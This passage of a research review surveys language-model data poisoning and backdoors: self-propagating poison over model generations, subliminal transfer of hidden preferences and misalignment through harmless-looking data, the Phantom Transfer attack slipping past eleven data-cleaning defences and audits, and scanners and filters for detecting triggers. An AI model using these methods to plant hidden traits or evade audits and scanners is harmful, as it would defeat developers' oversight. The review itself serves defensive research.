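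Liang and colleagues report that the downstream model also misbehaves, which counting poisoned answers alone doesn't show. Attack success rates were comparable to those on the upstream model. They also repeated the process for five generations, fine-tuning each model on synthetic data from the one before. Ordinary attacks lost most of their success after the first generation, while the new attack's success rate stayed stable and in some cases rose.

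This is the closest that the experiments come to self-propagating poison, because nobody added any after the first generation. But the researchers carried the data from each model to the next themselves. For the poison to spread outside the laboratory, a developer at every generation has to choose the infected model as a source and fail to notice the poison in its output. The tests also made it easier for the poison to spread, because the questions came from different parts of the same public datasets that the researchers had used to build the poisoned training data. A developer with very different questions might collect less of it.

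The ratio also misses any influence that leaves no visible poison in the text, such as hidden signals in answers that look clean.

### How this differs from model collapse

Models that train on the output of earlier models can gradually lose quality and variety over generations, even without an attacker. This is called model collapse. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) distinguish it from poisoning mainly by intent, since a poisoner makes malicious examples for a purpose, while collapse comes from errors that accumulate by themselves. They attribute collapse to limited samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

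They describe the data for each generation as a mixture:

D_t = (1 − λ_t) × D_0 + λ_t × p_t

D_0 is human-written data, p_t is the current model's output, and λ_t is the share of model-written data in generation t. When λ_t is large, the next model learns mostly from text in which rare patterns are already a little rarer than in human writing. Common patterns then increasingly replace rare ones, and the model's output becomes less varied.

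An extreme case, with no human data after the first generation, shows how this affects poison. Suppose a model answers a question with "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10% of the time. The next model learns from a limited number of these answers, so its share of "coffee" may be 8% or 12%. Eventually a sample contains only one of the two words, and every later model gives only that answer. Because the errors are as likely to raise the share of "coffee" as to lower it, its average across many such chains of models stays at 10%, so "coffee" must be the surviving answer in 10% of them. Xie and Hu report the general result that each outcome takes over with a probability equal to its original share.

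By the same reasoning, poison in 0.05% of answers would disappear from 99.95% of such chains, while poison in 64.53% of answers would take over in nearly two-thirds of them. Real models are much more complicated than a choice between two words, but the example suggests that collapse would tend to erase ordinary poison and preserve poison that appears in most answers. Cautious text-generation settings would strengthen this tendency, since they make a model choose its most probable words more often and drop rare ones sooner.

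Collapse makes a model worse in general, so developers can detect it with standard tests and simple measures of how varied the model's wording is, whereas a backdoor can survive in a model that does well on every standard test. Xie and Hu note that fresh human data in each generation can prevent collapse, and that watermarks, hidden marks in model-written text, could help developers filter that text out. Filtering would also block poison in model-written text from the web, but it doesn't help a developer who has chosen the infected model to write its training data.

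## Traits carried by a model's harmless-looking answers

The poison in the Virus Infection Attack is readable text, so a developer who inspects the synthetic data might find it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data with no mention of it. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers. They then train a "student", the same model without the instruction, only on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

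*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, in one of the original experiments, training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls made student models choose owls 48 percentage points more often. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted broad misalignment, the kind that training on insecure code can cause, even after they removed numbers with negative associations. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes that effect as modest and diffuse.

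The student usually has to start from the same base model as the teacher. According to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the effect fell almost to zero when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o and the student was Alibaba's Qwen. Numbers generated by one company's model would therefore have little effect on a competitor's unrelated model.

### How numbers can carry a preference

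Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ_T. Let J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to changes in the weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ_T. A student that starts at the base and takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs changes its own weights by Δ_S:

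Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T, so Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the step size. Because the last expression can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A model with different starting weights has a different J, so imitating the same outputs may change that model in an unrelated way.

The same thing happens in a small image network. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues using a network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that the teacher's training ignored. After the teacher had learned to read handwritten digits, the student was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on pictures of random noise. The student also learned to read digits, although its training included no pictures of them.

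The theorem doesn't fully explain the student's preference for cats. It covers only one small training step and gives no estimate of how far the student moves. Also, the teacher and student in the basic experiment have identical weights and differ only in their instructions. Researchers have therefore looked for the signal in the numbers themselves.

*It's owl in the numbers* proposes that some words and numbers are entangled. A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but the model chooses among them using an internal list of only a few thousand values, so it can't give every token a fully independent direction. Whatever makes "owl" more likely may therefore also make a certain number slightly more likely. A student that learns to write this number would then also become more likely to write "owl". A reader objected that even random directions hardly overlap in a space with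 thousands of dimensions, so the shortage of dimensions alone can't explain strong links. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested the idea with a preference for a particular digit. Entangled tokens contributed, but the effect was small, and other tokens may carry most of an ordinary preference.

Those other tokens may be the few on which teachers disagree, which Schrodi and colleagues call divergence tokens. A cat-loving and an owl-loving teacher would write the same next digit at most points in a sequence, but at some points several digits are about equally likely, and the instruction determines which one the teacher writes. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears when the student's training skips the divergence tokens.

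*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examines what the student learns rather than which tokens teach it. The instruction to love cats acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student acquires the same direction. Morgulis and Hewitt tested this by giving the teacher a steering vector instead of an instruction. The student's activity shifted along that vector, mainly in the layers where they had added it to the teacher. They also trained a vector on the numbers alone, and it closely matched the original. This account is compatible with a role for divergence tokens, which could be where the vector affects the text.

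### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Many developers don't fine-tune all of a model's weights. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they leave a table of weights W₀ unchanged and train a small correction to it, called an adapter:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction has, and α scales the correction. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, so the developer trains 64,000 numbers, 0.4% of the full table's count.

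In June 2026, Nief and colleagues reported that subliminal learning depends heavily on the LoRA rank. In Qwen2.5, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Transfer weakened at lower and higher ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. They concluded that the effect is a fragile artefact of LoRA.

They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In their wolf experiment, a student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present. The rate was 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT and 12.9% with no system prompt. Most of the effect came from the adapter's influence at the word "Qwen". The default prompt had in effect become an unplanned trigger,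 so a developer who tests the model without it could miss the preference.

Feng and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the claim about rank resulted partly from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. With 25,800 number sequences, the student named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly, so transfer doesn't require LoRA.

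The proposed explanation is that a fondness for cats is a simple change to the model. A low-rank adapter can't memorise thousands of sequences, so it learns the simple change that makes all of them more likely. A student with more capacity can memorise a small dataset, but memorising gets harder with every new sequence. At high ranks, training on 10,000 sequences 40 times had less effect than training on 25,800 different sequences twice.

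These are best cases for transmission, because Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer would more likely pick the learning rate whose trained model best predicts unseen number sequences. When the learning rate was chosen that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly did.

Results also differ between open models:

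| Student | Teacher with an instruction | Teacher with a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Yes, for some animals | Yes |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Yes | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 | No | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | No | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek (7B) | No | Yes |

All these results come from students that share the teacher's base model, but traits can also pass between different models. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on a million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama student then named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80% of its answers.

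### Paraphrases of sentences that insult dolphins

Few developers train chatbots on random numbers. In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a trait, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They instructed the teacher to love an animal and had it paraphrase statements about other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that changed the meaning or contained words related to the animal.

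These students chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for elephants and wolves were below three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher paraphrase attacks on its favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The preference still passed to the student, with effects of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of the animal can't explain the result. In a check of the dolphin-loving teacher's accepted paraphrases, only 0.3% softened or reversed the insult.

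This complicates rewriting as a defence. Having a model rewrite web pages may remove gibberish, but a new model trained on the rewritten pages may also acquire the rewriter's preferences if the two share a base model. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model and only preferences for animals, so it is unclear how far their result extends.

### Preferences that pass between model families

Draganov and colleagues designed the Phantom Transfer attack to pass a hidden preference even to unrelated models. A teacher model with a favourable attitude to a person, country or religion gives short answers to a standard collection of everyday requests. Filters then remove answers that refer to the target or show any detectable sympathy for it. The remaining answers look like data for teaching a chatbot to be brief. In the pro-British dataset, for example, the teacher describes an API as "A software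 intermediary."

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as teachers, and models from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI as students. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The attack worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. The main exception was GPT-4.1 as a pro-Stalin teacher, perhaps because its safety training kept it from adopting the role.

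They then trained three more students on answers from Gemma 3. The table shows how often each student named the target when asked for a favourite, such as a religion. Students trained on clean data never named it.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 96% | 12% |

The theorem about imitation can't explain these results because the starting weights differ. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from similar pre-training text, so they all associate a faint slant in wording with the same target. Poisoning worked best with requests that leave room for such a slant. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

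Feng and colleagues found some of this slant in the data. About one in 200 answers in the Catholicism dataset contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". Phantom Transfer may therefore work more like very faint propaganda than like the number experiments it grew out of.

### Eleven defences and three kinds of audit

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that clean the data before training, one of which was only a control that removed 10% of the answers at random. The other ten included filters for unusual word frequencies, four methods that look for odd clusters or outliers, a model that judged the answers after being given full details of the attack and its target, and a model that paraphrased every answer. They also included a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, which few defenders would have.

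The filters based on word frequencies and on a model's judgement flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about as many as in clean data. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of the defences.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Trained classifier | Every answer paraphrased |
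|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

No defence stopped the attack on all four targets, which supports the main claim. But Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing as marginal, which understates paraphrasing's effect on the Reagan attack. The classifier also stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely. The increase for the United Kingdom after paraphrasing suggests the individual figures are noisy.

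A better judge may also help. When Feng and colleagues used a newer model to filter freshly generated pro-Catholic answers, students trained at rank 1 on the remaining answers named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from one training run, but it weakens the claim that nobody can filter out the poison, even knowing how it got there.

Audits of the finished model had mixed results. Direct questions about what the model likes raised suspicion in 100% of tests on a poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests on a clean one. Starting a sentence about the model's loyalties and letting the model finish it worked inconsistently. An automated auditor, which questions a model over many steps, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

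In a backdoored version, mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Direct questions and unfinished sentences revealed much less about this version. The direct questions didn't contain the trigger, so they could reveal little. The automated auditor did poorly on both versions.

### A preference that also reaches the target's neighbours

Phantom Transfer is better at affecting many models than at planting one exact preference. The student models acquired a broader preference than the attacker intended. When Draganov and colleagues also counted answers that named something similar to the target, GPT-4.1's rate for Catholicism rose from 64% to 88% (with Christianity and Eastern Orthodoxy included), and its rate for Stalin rose from 33% to 55%.

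This didn't happen for every target. In GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate for Reagan was 64% on the broader measure and 78% on the narrow one. That would be impossible if both measures were applied to the same answers, so small differences between them mean little.

The backdoor's trigger was also imprecise. References to the United States made models favour Catholicism too, though less than references to Reagan did. Unrelated words such as "jazz" had much less effect.

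An attacker would also struggle to predict how strongly a given model will respond. Qwen3 was the most susceptible of the three additional students for Reagan and the least for Catholicism. Gemma 4 barely responded to the Reagan data, even though it belongs to the same family as the teacher. In a larger test with 30 public figures, a model's preference tended to grow more for figures it already favored, but this pattern was weak in the largest model. The attack affected preferences for more of the figures as the student grew from 4 billion to 27 billion weights.

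### When the share matters and when the count does

The 250-document study found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In tests of Phantom Transfer on Gemma 3, however, doubling the number of poisoned answers from 2,000 to 4,000 gave no advantage when their share stayed at 40%. Feng and colleagues also found that diluting pro-Reagan data with clean answers weakened the effect at every adapter rank, and that small shares of poison had no effect.

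Other attacks in the literature suggest a pattern:

| Attack | Does clean data compete with the poison? | What success mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare trigger | Hardly | Number of poisoned documents |
| Switching language after a trigger | Hardly | Number of poisoned examples |
| Nightshade, aimed at one word | Yes, pictures of that concept | Share of the concept's data |
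| Bias towards a company, no trigger | Yes, text about the company | Probably share (weak evidence) |
| Making a model worse in general | Yes, all of it | Share of the whole dataset |
| Phantom Transfer, no trigger | Yes, answers to similar requests | Share of the whole dataset |

A simplified calculation shows why competition could make the difference. Let x be the strength of a model's preference, where clean answers fit best at x = 0 and poisoned ones at x = 1. If the poison's share is ε, training tries to minimise the average error:

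error = ε(x − 1)² + (1 − ε)x², which is smallest at x = ε

The strength of the preference equals the poison's share of the dataset, however large the dataset is. If x instead measures the behaviour after a secret trigger, the second term disappears because clean text never contains the trigger. The error is then smallest at x = 1 for any poison share above zero, and the attacker only needs enough examples for training to reach that point. Real models are far more complicated, but the calculation matches the direction of both results.

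A comment on *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* offers a similar explanation, that clean data is "pushing back" against the poison. It cites a test in which Draganov and colleagues combined poisoned answers to open-ended requests with filler, which was either clean answers or poisoned answers to narrow questions. The attack worked much better with the poisoned filler. The clean answers may have undone some of the poison's effect, but the narrow answers may also have carried some signal of their own.

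The two studies also differ in training stage, with one mostly testing pre-training and the other fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues compared only two dataset sizes. A more direct test would be to dilute the backdoored version of Phantom Transfer, which has a trigger, with clean data. If competition is the reason, the clean data should weaken it less than it weakens the version without a trigger.

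The number of examples from the teacher model can still matter when they make up a large share of the training data. In the experiments with number sequences, all the data came from a teacher that preferred cats, but students with high-rank adapters barely acquired the preference from 10,000 sequences and acquired it strongly from 500,000.

A trait is probably less likely to spread through harmless-looking answers by accident than in a deliberate demonstration. Suppose a chatbot with a slight political bias writes 2% of the text in a new training set, and people and other models write the rest. Much of that other text competes with the bias, and the new model may have a different base. By contrast, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that existing demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, all from the biased teacher.

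Distillation can meet all of these conditions without an attacker. A company may use one model to generate a large fine-tuning dataset, then train another copy of the same base model on it. The two models start from the same weights, and if the first has picked up an unwanted trait, all of the fine-tuning data comes from a model with that trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, give the example of a politically biased model that generates code or mathematical reasoning to train its successors.

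### Ten generations of owls

In August 2026, Xie and Hu still described whether such traits survive repeated distillation as a question worth investigating. A month later, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5 in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They fine-tuned the first teacher on text about owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the base model trained only on number sequences from the previous generation.

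When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers always mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and to 21.1% in the tenth generation, averaged over three chains. The untouched base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

Most of the loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. In each later step, the rate fell to about 90% of its previous value on average. This ratio is analogous to the reproduction ratio for visible poison, and because it is below one, the preference shrinks even when every training example comes from the previous generation. The decline is slow, and Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the preference would eventually reach zero.

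The three chains are also not a fair sample. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because the first teacher wrote many usable number sequences. Among eight teachers trained in the same way, the share of usable sequences ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, the filter removed nearly everything, and the preference did not transfer. All the models in the study shared one base model. It is still unknown what happens when a student learns from several teachers and only some of them have the trait.

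A preference that has disappeared from a model's answers may also remain in its internal activity. Without a system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the original teachers. When Vo and colleagues added the students' shift to the base model, the base model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, also without a system prompt. Testing the students' behaviour only without a system prompt would therefore have missed the trait.

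Earlier defences against subliminal learning required the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown one by fine-tuning the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills that each dataset teaches should vary. They estimate the trait's direction from the average weight change Δ̄ and a matrix S, which measures how much the changes vary:

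estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Applying the inverse of S shrinks the directions that vary a lot between datasets and leaves the consistent ones. A developer can amplify the resulting direction, see what the model starts talking about, and then subtract that direction from the weights. In tests on Qwen2.5, the method identified hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill. But it always produces some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to decide what the direction represents.

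## Detecting poison in data and in models

The best time to find poison is before training, when a developer can delete a bad document instead of repairing a model. But poison can be so rare that nearly everything even a good filter flags is clean. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches all 250 but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It then flags about a million clean documents, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter would have to flag only one in 400,000 clean documents.

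A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses only 1% of the data, which may be acceptable. But reading the flagged documents would take one person about eight working years at a minute each, so the developer may remove the poison without ever learning that it was there.

Real filters also miss poison. *Token by Token, Compromised*, a 2026 study of backdoors in models that handle both text and images, tested text scanners on prompts that contained triggers. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts whose trigger was look-alike characters, but the scanners flagged almost none of the prompts whose trigger was an added word.

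### Looking for unusual examples

Most data filters assume that poison looks different from clean data. They disagree about what to measure:

| Test | What counts as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | The example is far from the average of its class |
| Slab | The example is far from that average along the line joining the two classes' averages |
| Loss | A model trained on all the data fits the example badly |
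| Singular-value decomposition | The example doesn't fit the few patterns that describe most of the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Even the closest other examples are far away |
| Spectral signatures | The example's features are extreme in the direction in which its class varies most |
| Activation clustering | The example falls in the smaller of two groups within its class |

The last two tests use the features that a neural network has already learned from the suspect data. A backdoored network needs some internal signal for the trigger, so poisoned examples may share a feature that other members of their class lack. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, scores each example x as follows:

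score(x) = ((F(x) − μ) · v)²

F(x) is the example's list of features, μ is the average for its class, and v is the direction in which the class varies most. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* examined the first five tests in the table. The tests stopped every earlier attack tried, but not new attacks designed to get past them. With 3% poison, the new attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

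These attacks place many poisoned examples close together, so each has near neighbours and passes the nearest-neighbour test. Fitting a whole cluster also reduces the model's training loss more than fitting a lone point, which helps the poison pass the loss test. For tests based on distance from the centre, the attacker calculates the most harmful position within the limit. The paper proves that for some simple two-class models, the attacker needs only two distinct examples, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary. The experiments used linear models and an attacker who knew the clean data and the test data, so they show what a very well-informed attacker could do.

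Activation clustering has mixed results too. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested it on four clean-label backdoors. It cut one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 4%, but the other three still worked about 90% of the time.

### Starting from two known poisons

Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, compares the training data with a few examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. Verification takes careful forensic work because people are bad at spotting this kind of poison. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and slightly altered pixels.

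SAGE first trains a network on a separate set of images, CIFAR-100, to give images with the same label similar features. It then scores each image x in the suspect dataset by its similarity to every verified example j:

poison score(x) = Σ w_j g_j ÷ Σ w_j, where w_j = exp(τ × similarity(x, j))

Here g_j is 1 if the verified example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more. It doesn't train on the verified examples, so it can't overfit them, and a very small set is enough. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Checking all 50,000 training images took four minutes.

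The table shows averages for three attacks on single pictures, each using 500 poisoned images. The ranges cover three strengths of pixel change. Bullseye polytope is a variant of feature collision that surrounds the target's features with poison.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with SAGE | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 | 272–506 |
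| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 | 336–358 |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 | 331–417 |

SAGE found nearly all the poison and removed at most 2% of the data. Against gradient matching at the middle strength, another filter, Deep k-NN, removed only 39 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy on clean images also fell by about five percentage points, although the filter discarded fewer than 0.5% of all images. Some other difference in training may therefore explain part of the drop in the attack's success rate, for SAGE as well as for Deep k-NN.

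SAGE did less well on other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six. Against the four backdoors, SAGE cut success rates from about 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. A competing method, FLARE, cut them further in most cases, but the resulting models classified only about half of clean images correctly.

The main obstacle is finding the first poisoned examples. If 1% of images are poisoned, an expert checking at random needs to examine about 200 to find two. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the expert would need to examine about 800,000 to find two. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident has exposed some of the poison. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned examples less alike, but they didn't test this.

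Records of where data came from can help regardless of what the poison looks like. A developer who finds one poisoned page and knows which site it came from can delete everything else from that site. Published hashes also help if the files were clean to begin with. Records of origin are less useful against comments planted under thousands of unrelated articles, because most of the text on each site is legitimate.

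### Outvoting the poison

A developer can also train in a way that limits the effect of undetected poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate slices, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice based only on the example's content, so adding an example affects one slice and therefore at most one vote.

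Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, 150 for "dog", 80 for "cat" and 20 for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which narrows the gap by two:

examples withstood = (150 − 80) ÷ 2 = 35

Changing 35 votes produces a 115 to 115 tie, so the guarantee is 35 if ties go to "dog" and 34 if they go to "cat". It holds however the poison is designed. For alterations to existing images, the guarantee is only about half as large, because altering an image removes it from one slice and may add the new version to another.

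A lead of 70 votes is unusually large, because models trained on small slices make many mistakes. Levine and Feizi report these results for CIFAR-10:

| Models | Images per model, on average | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images withstood | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | About 75 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | About 145 minutes |
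| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | About 300 minutes |

The fifth column gives the largest number of poisoned images at which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer. With 1,000 models, the vote classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly even without poisoning. Networks without this defence reached about 95% accuracy in Han and colleagues' tests. A guarantee against nine poisoned images lowers accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, while attacks that target a single image commonly use 500 poisoned images.

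The guarantee is much better on easier tasks. For handwritten digits, 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy and withstood 448 poisoned images. Another version of the method protects only against false labels and lets every model learn from all the images without their labels. On CIFAR-10, it reached 89% accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels.

Computing time depends on the size of the models. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained narrower networks on smaller slices of ImageNet, with the pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Training 16 such networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 for one large network, but classifying 50,000 pictures took 78 seconds instead of 14. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 18.3%, which would rule out the method for most purposes.

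Voting can also help when the amount of poison exceeds the guaranteed limit, because splitting the training data among the networks splits the poison too. Wang and Feizi added a trigger to 32 images, so each of the 16 networks saw about two of them. The backdoor worked 70% of the time on the single network and 23% of the time when the 16 networks voted. With 384 poisoned images, voting made almost no difference.

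By the same logic, dividing a language model's training text into 16 slices would leave about 16 of 250 poisoned documents in each, well below the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor in the Anthropic study. But the model trained on each slice would learn from only a sixteenth of the text, and combining 16 models' free-form answers is harder than counting votes for labels.

### Searching a finished model

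People who download a model usually can't inspect its training data. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. As described by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often recite poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
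2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each piece for signs of a trigger. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, makes its output more predictable and changes what it writes.
4. It places the ten best candidates before ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. In the cases it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the recited text or did not rank it among the top ten.

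Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The base rate problem also applies when someone scans a large collection of models. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the false alarm rate is 1%, only about 8% of the flagged models are backdoored.

The scanner can search for candidates without knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its final step used a special test for insecure code. A developer therefore still has to decide which kinds of behaviour to measure, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of what was planted. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and they planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. A model might memorise 250 web pages from pre-training less well.

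An outside test casts some doubt on how often models reproduce their poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to it. The test did not use Microsoft's full scanner. Comparing the model's internal activity with another model's did make the one relevant output stand out.

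Other methods search for the trigger directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. The methods instead found other strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, and such methods also find strings like these in clean models.

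Hughes and colleagues tried candidates one by one and found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But they had put the trigger in the pool, along with about 24,000 random tokens, and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The result shows that a defender can recognise the right trigger after trying it, but not that a defender could find a long phrase. Even two-token phrases number 576 million when drawn from 24,000 tokens.

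Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer from a known harmful action the circumstances that trigger it, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A defender can sometimes read the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors it was tested on. It failed on both backdoors that the attacker had trained to evade it, and those backdoors still worked every time. Any scanner that attackers can study has the same problem, and Microsoft's researchers warn that further training could make a trigger harder to find.

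Some scanners also flag too many clean models to be useful. In an early test, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labeled all five clean models "suspicious".

Behavioural audits, which look for bad answers rather than triggers, can also raise false alarms, as direct questions did in the Phantom Transfer experiments. Another approach is to monitor a model while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple probes of a model's internal activity distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, without any information about the trigger. The experiments used laboratory models with deliberately planted backdoors, so the probes might do worse on other models.

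### Tracing the poison and removing it

After a model makes a harmful mistake, the developer may want to know which training examples caused it. In 2022, Shawn Shan, later the first author of the Nightshade paper, and colleagues proposed a method for finding them. It groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then tests whether unlearning each group affects the mistake. It rules out groups that have no effect until, ideally, only the poison is left.

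Tracing a model's mistake back to poisoned data requires a known mistake and the original training data. Searching billions of documents also takes much more computation than searching 50,000 images. A developer without the data might get clues from the text that Microsoft's scanner makes the model recite, but that text can contain errors. Later methods can find documents linked to a particular feature inside a language model, as Vetter and colleagues did for the features behind emergent misalignment. Such a link shows where a trait might have come from but doesn't prove that someone planted it.

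Voting among models trained on separate slices of the data would make poison less work to trace and remove. Each example affects only one model, so the developer can start by searching the slices used to train the models that gave the wrong answer. After finding a poisoned example, the developer needs to retrain only the model trained on it.

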